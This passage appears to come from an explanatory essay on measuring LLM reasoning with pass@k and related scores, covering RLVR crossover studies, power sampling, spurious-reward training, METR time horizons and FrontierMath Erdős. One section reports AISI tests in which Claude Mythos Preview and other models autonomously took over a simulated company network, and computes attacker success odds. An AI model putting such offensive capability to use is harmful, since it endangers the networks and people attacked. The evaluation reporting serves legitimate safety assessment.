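| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
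| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from training. It made the 4B model more reliable but did not increase the number of problems it could solve. In eight runs, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

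This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' gains on AIME 2026, but part of the difference may be noise. Each AIME figure for power sampling comes from eight runs on 30 problems, so the standard error of a difference could be as high as 3 or 4 points. A real gain of 3 points could easily go unnoticed, and that is about what Zhou and colleagues found over sampling at a low temperature. They used 64 runs, enough to detect it. But a gain of that size would be well short of the 13 points that training added for Qwen3-4B on each of the two contests.

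The sampler may also have made too few attempts per block. Zhang and colleagues kept 16 blocks and ten attempts per block but allowed much longer responses, which raised the maximum block length from 192 tokens to 512. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more attempts. The AIME results are therefore stronger evidence against this sampler with these settings than against sharpening in general.

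Some evidence suggests that sharpening itself causes problems in long responses. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Once a model starts to repeat itself, each further repetition can become very probable, and a method that favors probable text will tend to keep it. Sharpening also favors a probable mistake as much as an equally probable solution, and on hard problems the mistake is often more probable.

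### One word, or 4% of the tokens

The trained model began its responses with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model opened in many different ways. Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself. In a second experiment, they compared the two models' most probable next tokens at each step. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and elsewhere they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

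| Method on the 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

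The word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the pass@1 improvement that training produced. Borrowing tokens recovered 90.5% of it, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

The first result is good evidence that the base model can solve problems it gets wrong with its usual openings. "Alright" is the same for all 120 problems and contains no information about how to solve them, so the additional correct solutions must come from the base model. The 3.2-point gain is larger than the 2-point spread that Zhang and colleagues saw between repeated runs of the base model. But the effect is fragile, since adding the word "I" removed half of it. The word "Alright" also came from the trained model. Without that model to copy, a researcher would have had to try many openings and use the correct answers to pick the best.

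The second result is much weaker evidence about the base model, though it recovers far more of the gain. Responses written this way averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 borrowed tokens per response. These tokens also depend on the problem. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 of its own samples. About three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, but 202 were to numbers, or roughly five per response. A borrowed number can correct a calculation. The trained model also had to read the response at every step to find where the two models differed.

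If a grandmaster overrules 4% of a chess player's moves, the player gets one or two corrections in a typical game. Those corrections may be enough to win, but they wouldn't show that the player had a grandmaster's ability all along. Most of the player's other moves could still be good, and so could most of the base model's other tokens.

The choice of tokens also matters. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement, the success rate was only 1.5 points higher than with "Alright" alone, whereas the trained model's tokens added 5.2 points. Fixed rules for inserting words the trained model often uses made the results worse. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, often before checking its work, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas cut its success rate to 4.5%. In one successful response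 with borrowed tokens, by contrast, "Wait" appeared just after a total, and the base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

The base model's uncertainty shows where help would be useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the base model's probabilities alone, where the two models' next-token probabilities would differ most. Given one such position and one other, the classifier ranked the first higher about 97% of the time. The base model lacks a dependable way to choose the right token at those positions.

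The base model may still choose the right tokens occasionally. In a larger run with hundreds of samples per problem, it solved 43.3% of the problems within 64 attempts on its own, slightly more than the 41.7% it solved within 16 attempts with borrowed tokens. On this measure, borrowing tokens helped about as much as taking four times as many samples.

The borrowed tokens also kept more variety than the trained model had on its own. Given 256 attempts, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model alone solved 61.6%. Mixing complete responses from the two models gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining the models within a response. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the lead over the base model runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues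 therefore don't claim that the borrowed tokens let the base model solve problems it could never have solved alone.

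## Does training make reliable what the model could already do?

Suppose RLVR raises a model's score on a benchmark from 30% to 45% with one sample per problem, but with 256 samples per problem, the base model solves 80% and the trained model only 75%. Many researchers conclude from such a crossover that training added no new ability. They think the base model could already solve these problems, and that training made some of its solutions frequent and others rare.

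The two averages alone don't support that conclusion. If the benchmark has 100 problems, 20 of the 75 that the trained model solves could be ones that the base model never solves. The argument also requires problem-by-problem evidence that the base model solves the problems the trained model solves, and evidence that the base model's lead isn't an accident of sampling or test settings.

### The crossover experiment

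Yue and colleagues took models that other groups had trained with RLVR and compared each with its base model. For mathematics, the base models were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and the six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. All the models sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response and no worked examples in the prompt. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small contest benchmarks.

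The trained models scored higher with one sample, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind. The curves were similar for programming tasks and math problems with pictures.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, 19 of which the base model had also solved. These lists fit the claim that training stays within what the base model can do, but they are short. If gains and losses were equally likely, the four AIME changes would all go the same way one time in eight. Some of the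 23 AIME successes may also be lucky guesses.

In a better-controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and, as training progressed, tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems | pass@256, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
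| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. So the drop in pass@256 may come mainly from training for too long on the same problems. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 even at k = 256, and three were ahead on the held-out problems. The base model therefore does not always lead at large k, even in this paper.

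A trained model's responses resemble each other more, so extra samples are less useful, but this explains only part of the loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Were the trained model's solutions already there?

To check whether the base model could have written the trained model's responses, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity. For a response of n tokens, this is

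perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(token))

where P is the probability that the base model gives each token after the text before it. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and more predictable text scores lower. The base model found the trained model's responses about as predictable as the more predictable of its own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already lay within the base model's distribution.

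That conclusion rests on only 16 responses per model to each of two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so a few decisive ones barely affect it. Suppose the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 90%. The perplexity is 1.11. If five of those tokens have a probability of 1% instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.14, yet the base model would choose all five about once in 10 billion attempts. A trained model could therefore differ from its base model at the steps that matter and still write text that has low perplexity under the base model. The experiment with borrowed tokens, where about 4% of the tokens recovered most of the gain from training, suggests that such steps exist.

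Distillation gave a different result from RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned from long solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k tested, which means pass@k can reveal when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. But this is only one distilled model, and the comparison doesn't show whether it learned new mathematical methods or just the habit of writing longer solutions.

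### When a crossover is more than noise

Graphs of pass@k often have no error bars, or a separate one at each k. Neither can establish a crossover, which is a claim about at least two values of k at once. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore tests the whole difference curve,

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

with both models answering the same problems. Estimates at neighboring values of k use the same responses, so an unlucky set of problems shifts a long stretch of the curve together. Yang allows for this by multiplying each problem's deviation from the average curve by a random number, using the same number at every k, and recalculating the curve 4,000 times. The spread of these curves gives a band with a 95% chance of containing the true curve at every k simultaneously. A crossover counts as established only if the whole band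 lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The models answered 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from a collection used to train DeepScaleR, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. On the graphs, the base model overtook all four models that Yue and colleagues had used between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B Qwen model met the criterion, and the top of its band was less than 0.1 points below zero. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of at least one false positive, and this crossover was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

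This result leaves the crossovers unconfirmed but does not refute them. At k = 128, the three Qwen models trained from the larger base models in Yue and colleagues' study scored 1.7 to 2.5 points below those base models, a difference that is hard to detect with 1,000 problems. In simulations based on one of the other models, the test confirmed a real crossover only 14% of the time. Yang also didn't use Minerva, so the 9-point gap there remains untested.

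As with average accuracy, adding problems helps much more than adding samples per problem. With 512,000 responses in total, a test using 4,000 problems and 128 samples each would detect DeepScaleR's loss 88% of the time at a strict threshold, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems and 512 samples each.

### How a token limit can hide or create a crossover

A response cut off by the token limit counts as wrong, and base models often write longer or less disciplined responses than their trained versions, so the same limit can hurt them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

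| Token limit | Base responses that hit it | Trained responses that hit it | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | none |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | visible, not established |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | established |

With the shortest token limit, the RLVR model scored higher than the base model at every k. More than half of the apparent gain at k = 1 came from the base model running out of tokens.

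Two models trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B were still 29 and 38 points ahead of it at k = 128, by far the largest leads in the comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its responses within 8k tokens, so much of the difference may come from the trained models having learned to finish their responses rather than from better reasoning.

A token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. DeepScaleR and ProRL were trained from the same base model. On programming tasks with a limit of 8k tokens, neither was shown to score lower than the base model. With a limit of 2k tokens, both scored lower at every k up to 64, and between 61% and 82% of their responses hit the limit, compared with 50% of the base model's.

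### Four models with room to finish

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and tested four models with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 128 samples per problem. In the table, a problem is "lost" if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did, and "gained" in the reverse case. Yang reports the losses, and the gains can be calculated from them because the trained model's lead at k = 128 equals (gains − losses) / 1,060.

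| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | 21 | 22 |

Both 1.5B models have an established crossover, starting somewhere between about 11 and 63 samples, while neither 7B model has an established loss. Size may not explain this difference, since the 7B models were also trained differently.

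Every trained model solved some problems that its base model had failed in all 128 attempts. These gains don't fit the claim that training only concentrates what the base model can do, if that means the trained model solves only a subset of the problems its base model solves. They don't prove new ability, though, because a base model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem would fail all 128 attempts about half the time.

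Mingjie Liu and colleagues intended ProRL as a reply to this kind of pessimism. In a 2025 paper, they argued that RLVR can expand a model's reasoning boundary if training lasts long enough and covers varied subjects. On Yang's problems, ProRL had the largest gain of the four with one sample but also an established loss at large k, so prolonged training did not prevent a crossover on contest mathematics. It may still have expanded the boundary in other subjects, which Yang's main test does not include.

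### Equal success rates, different results

In Yang's data, ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 samples. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. The usual explanation of a crossover, that training makes easy problems easier and hard ones harder, is therefore incomplete, because it implies that two problems with the same success rate before training would have about the same rate afterwards.

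Sampling error can't explain this. When Yang split the 128 trained responses into halves, the first problem had 53 and 52 successes in 64, and the second had none in either half. The two base success rates may not be exactly equal, since 14 successes in 128 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 18%. But across all the problems, a single smooth curve relating new success rates to old ones would have to rise somewhere by at least 5.9 points for each point of the old rate, more than twice the steepest slope of Yang's fitted curve. Yang rejects the single-curve explanation in all 20 datasets, including ones from programming tasks and from models outside the Qwen family.

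One reason for the difference may be how the wrong responses are distributed. Yang starts from an idealized form of training that raises each response's probability to a power α, as power sampling does, and also multiplies the weight of every correct response by a fixed factor. If p is the success probability before training and q the one after, then

log(q/(1 − q)) = α · log(p/(1 − p)) + h + r

where r is the logarithm of the reward factor and h depends on the problem:

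h = log(Σ s(y)^α over right responses / Σ s(y)^α over wrong responses)

Here s(y) is the probability of response y divided by the total probability of all right responses if y is right, or of all wrong responses if y is wrong. When α = 1, both sums equal 1, so h is zero and q depends only on p. When α is above 1, each sum is larger if most of the probability is on a few responses.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, with a single correct response to each. On the first problem, its errors are spread evenly over 90 different responses. On the second, they are all the same response. With α = 2 and a reward factor of 5, the success rate rises to 85% on the first problem and falls to 6% on the second. Training rewards the correct response equally in both cases, but on the second problem, sharpening favors the one wrong response more than the reward favors the correct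 one.

Such differences can produce a crossover even when hard problems improve on average. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 1%, and training raises one to 7% and lowers the other to zero. The average rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, but the average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. In Yang's fitted models, hard problems improved on average. When Yang replaced the varied outcomes at each starting rate with their average, ProRL's crossover disappeared and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51.

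### Problems that training locks

The losses in the 32k test came from 33 problems for each of the two 1.5B models, or 3.1% of the benchmark. Across the models with a crossover, the share was between about 2% and 3%. Without these problems, the trained models lead at k = 128, almost by definition, because the 33 are all the problems that training lost. A fairer check removes 33 of the hardest problems that the base model solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The crossovers remain, so the losses come from particular problems and aren't spread evenly over the hard ones.

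Some of these problems may appear lost only by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing 128 times in a row, even if training changed nothing. Of the 27 problems the base model solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 12 and DeepScaleR never solved 16. But chance would produce gains as often as losses, so it poorly explains a net loss of more than 20 problems. In Yang's test of ProRL with a 16k limit, the model still failed to solve 13 of 22 lost problems after 4,352 attempts at each.

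On the lost problems, the trained models almost always finished and gave a clearly marked answer. A single wrong answer made up more than half of their responses, compared with 32% on equally hard problems they could still solve. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

Yang tried to get ProRL to solve nine of these problems by giving it the beginning of a correct solution from the base model. With up to 128 tokens, none of 288 continuations reached the right answer. With 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the entire solution, 44 of 256 did. On one geometry problem in the 32k test, the trained model found the overlap between regions that leads to the right answer, 179/250. It then wrote that its first calculation might have been correct, and it answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 responses.

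### What a success rate says about further training

The success probability p seems a natural measure of how close a model is to solving a problem reliably, because RLVR needs a correct sample to strengthen. The chance that a group of 16 training samples contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^16:

| Success probability | Chance of a correct response in a group of 16 |
|---|---|
| 10.9% (14 of 128) | 84% |
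| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The learnability argument for caring about rare successes is that a problem with p = 1% would give the training algorithm something to reward about nine times as often as one with p = 0.1%.

The argument doesn't fully explain the results on the two AIME problems. If ProRL had trained on either of them, 84% of its first groups of 16 responses would have contained a correct one, so a shortage of correct responses can't explain why the model learned to solve one problem and lost the ability to solve the other. If ProRL didn't train on them, their success rates changed because of what the model learned from other problems, and p has even less to do with the result.

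Any score that depends only on p, including pass@k and pass^k, is the same for these two problems before training, which makes them look equally close to reliable success. Majority voting also takes the wrong answers into account. To predict the effect of training, an experimenter could start by recording how often the most common wrong answer occurs, which needs no additional samples. This would be an imperfect guide, because the base model's most common wrong answer became the trained model's answer in only half the cases. The success rate is still useful for predicting the average over many problems.

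Yang also trained five models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to see whether the training method matters. Four used GRPO, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 responses and, in one case, a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, learning to reproduce written solutions. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems and drew 4,096 samples for each of the 700 hardest.

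All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind, trailing by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000 at k = 4,096. Only the version with groups of 8 meets Yang's criterion for a crossover, and none of the four deficits at k = 4,096 is clearly different from zero. The deficits are also much smaller than the 23-point improvement that the groups-of-8 version had with one sample. The fine-tuned model improved by only 12 points with one sample, but it led the base model by a significant margin at every k and was 24 problems ahead at k = 4,096.

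Group size made little visible difference, though differences of a few problems are too small to rank the versions. If missing rare solutions were the main problem, larger groups should help preserve them. When each response has a 1% chance of being correct (p = 1%), a group of 4 has a 4% chance of containing a correct response, compared with 15% for a group of 16. Variety clearly fell after training. The base model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem, the fine-tuned model 9, and the GRPO models about 4.

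### Agents and curricula

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that training can add abilities when a model has to gather information step by step. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run has at most T rounds of searching. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director must first find out who the director is and then search for that person. If each run allows only one search, adding more runs can't help except through a lucky guess.

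Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, half of which needed this kind of dependent search. They trained one version with GRPO and another to imitate expert runs on the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Type of question | Base model | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
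| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO model was slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64. This pattern is the opposite of a crossover and is hard to describe as making existing abilities more reliable. But the model gained only five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. The model also gained three mathematics questions and lost three, although mathematics was not part of the training.

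Zhai and colleagues call the result a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but their analysis of how it happened is closer to Yue and colleagues' view. They found that training had shifted probability toward search strategies the base model already used, and that most of what was new was in how the agent reasoned about what it found. The claim that the base model can't solve the five new questions also goes beyond the data, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt fails 64 times in a row more than half the time.

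The difference between GRPO and imitation is better supported. GRPO solved nine dependent-search questions that imitation didn't, and imitation solved one that GRPO didn't. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. Imitation also reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15. In Yang's experiment, however, it was supervised fine-tuning that widened coverage. Learning from examples can apparently have either effect, perhaps depending on how varied the examples are.

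Another approach is to supply solutions to problems that the model can't yet solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they drew 256 samples per problem to find problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

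This method mixes distillation with RLVR because it uses the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues accept that distillation can add abilities, so the result doesn't contradict their claim about RLVR. The result is still interesting because about 60 worked solutions might be enough to add abilities. To show that, Cai and colleagues would need to compare their models with versions trained only on the teacher's solutions, but they mainly compare them with the base models and ordinary RLVR.

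Some of their numbers also look doubtful. Before the new training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long mathematical reasoning, has a pass@1 of 0% and a pass@256 of only 16.7% on AIME 2024. These scores more likely reflect failures to finish or format the answer than an inability to solve the problems, and training that fixed such failures would raise pass@256 without teaching the model any mathematics. The counts of unsolved problems also don't match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply that the base model left 53 problems unsolved, but the reported count is 86.

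### Improvement from one problem or from random rewards

Some gains need so little training that the training probably didn't teach the model much. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used a single problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen math problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. A single math problem can't teach a model chemistry, so the chemistry must already have been in the model, and training must have changed how the model used it.

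Even a useless reward can help. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate after training with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three rewards of this kind for its own tests:

- A random reward, which gives each response 1 or 0 with equal probability.
- An inverted reward, which gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones.
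- A reward for matching the model's most frequent answer on questions where that answer is wrong.

With a random reward, right and wrong responses earn the same reward on average, so the pushes toward and away from any kind of response should cancel out over many GRPO groups. If accuracy improves anyway, the improvement can't come from information in the rewards.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to a side effect of the training algorithm GRPO, which clips its updates to limit how far one step can change a token's probability. Under random rewards, the clipped updates mainly change how spread out the model's choices are. If the choices become more concentrated, the effect could resemble lowering the temperature, which by itself greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500. The gain would then come from using existing skills more consistently.

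The other explanation is memorization. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the training activates answers memorized from leaked test questions, and the title of *Reasoning or Memorization?* also names contaminated data as the cause. To study the mechanism, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumption is risky because genuine improvement would look the same. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, which makes it less likely that the model had memorized them, but it could still have memorized the test questions.

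Improvement after a little training is therefore good evidence that something useful was already in the model, but it doesn't identify what. It could be a method of solving problems, a stored answer, or the ability to finish a response and mark the answer clearly, and only the first is an ability to reason. A gain from brief training on one model also doesn't show what another model learned from thousands of training steps on varied problems. Testing on problems written after the model's training data ended would rule out stored answers, and a generous token limit with a lenient answer checker would remove most of the gain that comes merely from learning to finish and mark the answer.

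## Does the right measure depend on its purpose?

Pass@k suits a mathematician who wants to settle an open conjecture, because the model can fail 99 times if the hundredth attempt produces a proof that a computer can check. A hospital can't calculate drug doses with a model that is right only once in 100 attempts, so pass^k suits it better. Perhaps people who seem to disagree about what counts as an ability just have different uses in mind.

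### The price of another attempt

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The expected number of attempts up to the first success, E, is one attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, a fresh start:

E = 1 + (1 − p)·E, so E = 1/p

On problem A, where 5% of samples are right, it takes an average of 20 attempts to get a correct answer. On problem B, where 30% are right, it takes 3.3. Someone who wants a 95% chance of at least one correct answer on A needs to plan for 59 attempts.

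Each attempt also needs checking. If each attempted proof of A costs $2 to generate and a mathematician charges $50 to read it, a correct proof takes 20 attempts and costs $1,040 on average, of which $1,000 is for reading. With a free and reliable automatic checker, the average falls to $40.

Someone who has to act on the first answer gets no benefit from retries. If acting on a right answer brings a gain of V, acting on a wrong one brings a loss of L, and p is the probability that the answer is right, then acting has a positive expected gain only when p·V is greater than (1 − p)·L. On problem A, where p is 0.05, L has to be less than a nineteenth of V.

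Many real cases lie in between, because a failure may end the search. If each failed attempt does so with probability d, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + d·(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the model can keep trying, its chance of eventually succeeding is 100% when failures have no consequences, 46% when half of them end the search, and 30% when the first failure is final.

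### A network attack completed in 3 of 10 attempts

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simulated computer networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a company network to taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

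AISI concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. One success is a reasonable standard, since a break-in does damage whether or not the attacker could repeat it. But the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so failed attempts had no consequences for the attacker. With p = 30%, nine attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. If defenders noticed half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out, the chance would be at most 46%, however many attempts the attacker planned. AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

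The right measure also depends on whose risk it describes. An attacker who tries each of ten similar companies once, with a 30% chance of success each time, has a 97% chance of breaking into at least one, which is what pass@10 measures. Each company's own risk is still 30%, which corresponds to pass@1.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of either. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If an unchanged model succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, randomly splitting the attempts into two groups of ten would divide the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence that the newer version is stronger. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never did.

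The earlier failure on Cooling Tower also didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial control systems. The simulation is about attacking those systems, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part.

### The same model at 50% and at 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to a model's results on more than a hundred software tasks and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%.

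On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, according to the METR statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, these figures imply success rates of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 63% on two-hour tasks. So a user who can check the work and repeat it might give the model a five-hour task, while one who needs 80% reliability would need to keep tasks to about half an hour.

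The choice of threshold also changed which model ranked first. At 50%, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had published, but at 80% its horizon was 27 minutes, behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32, though that gap may be noise. METR attributed the large difference between Opus 4.5's two figures to the model's relatively good results on long tasks. One commenter on the post counted that it succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. A curve that can only fall as tasks get longer can't fit that pattern well, so the 27-minute figure is a doubtful guide to how the model does on half-hour tasks.

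The 50% figure is uncertain too, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate by 11% using a larger set of 228 tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

When a model fails a task near its 50% time horizon, a second attempt can have much less than a 50% chance of success. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, it fails half of all first attempts, but two-thirds of those failures are on tasks it never completes. A second attempt after a failure would therefore succeed only about 17% of the time. Someone deciding whether to retry needs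 the success rates of individual tasks, which the horizon doesn't give.

People who need much higher reliability will find it harder to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even for a single task, showing a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

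### Two solved problems or five

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

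Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Counting every attempt, it solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Five is the more useful number for mathematics, because one valid proof settles a conjecture. The other models didn't get the extra attempts, so two is better for comparing models, and it is the only one Epoch AI reports as a benchmark score. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related benchmark of open problems, where each model gets four runs per problem and needs only one solution that a mathematician has confirmed.

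The score of two also depends on OpenAI's prices. GPT-6 Astra had no published prices when Adamczewski and Bloom tested it for *FrontierMath Erdős*, so their software used an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. They later recalculated each cost and excluded the benchmark run's solution to problem 1, which was over budget at $405. If prices had been 26% lower, that solution would have counted and the score would have been three, without any change to the model.

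Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. This average applies to someone working through a list like theirs, but not to someone who wants one particular conjecture settled. Problem 74 cost $159 per solution on average, while for most of the others nobody knows whether any number of attempts by this model would solve them. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

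### What purpose leaves open

The cases show that purpose can settle how to use a success rate. The attacker and the company can agree that p is 30%, and each can reasonably care about a different consequence of it. Much of the argument over which score is correct disappears once people say what they want the score for.

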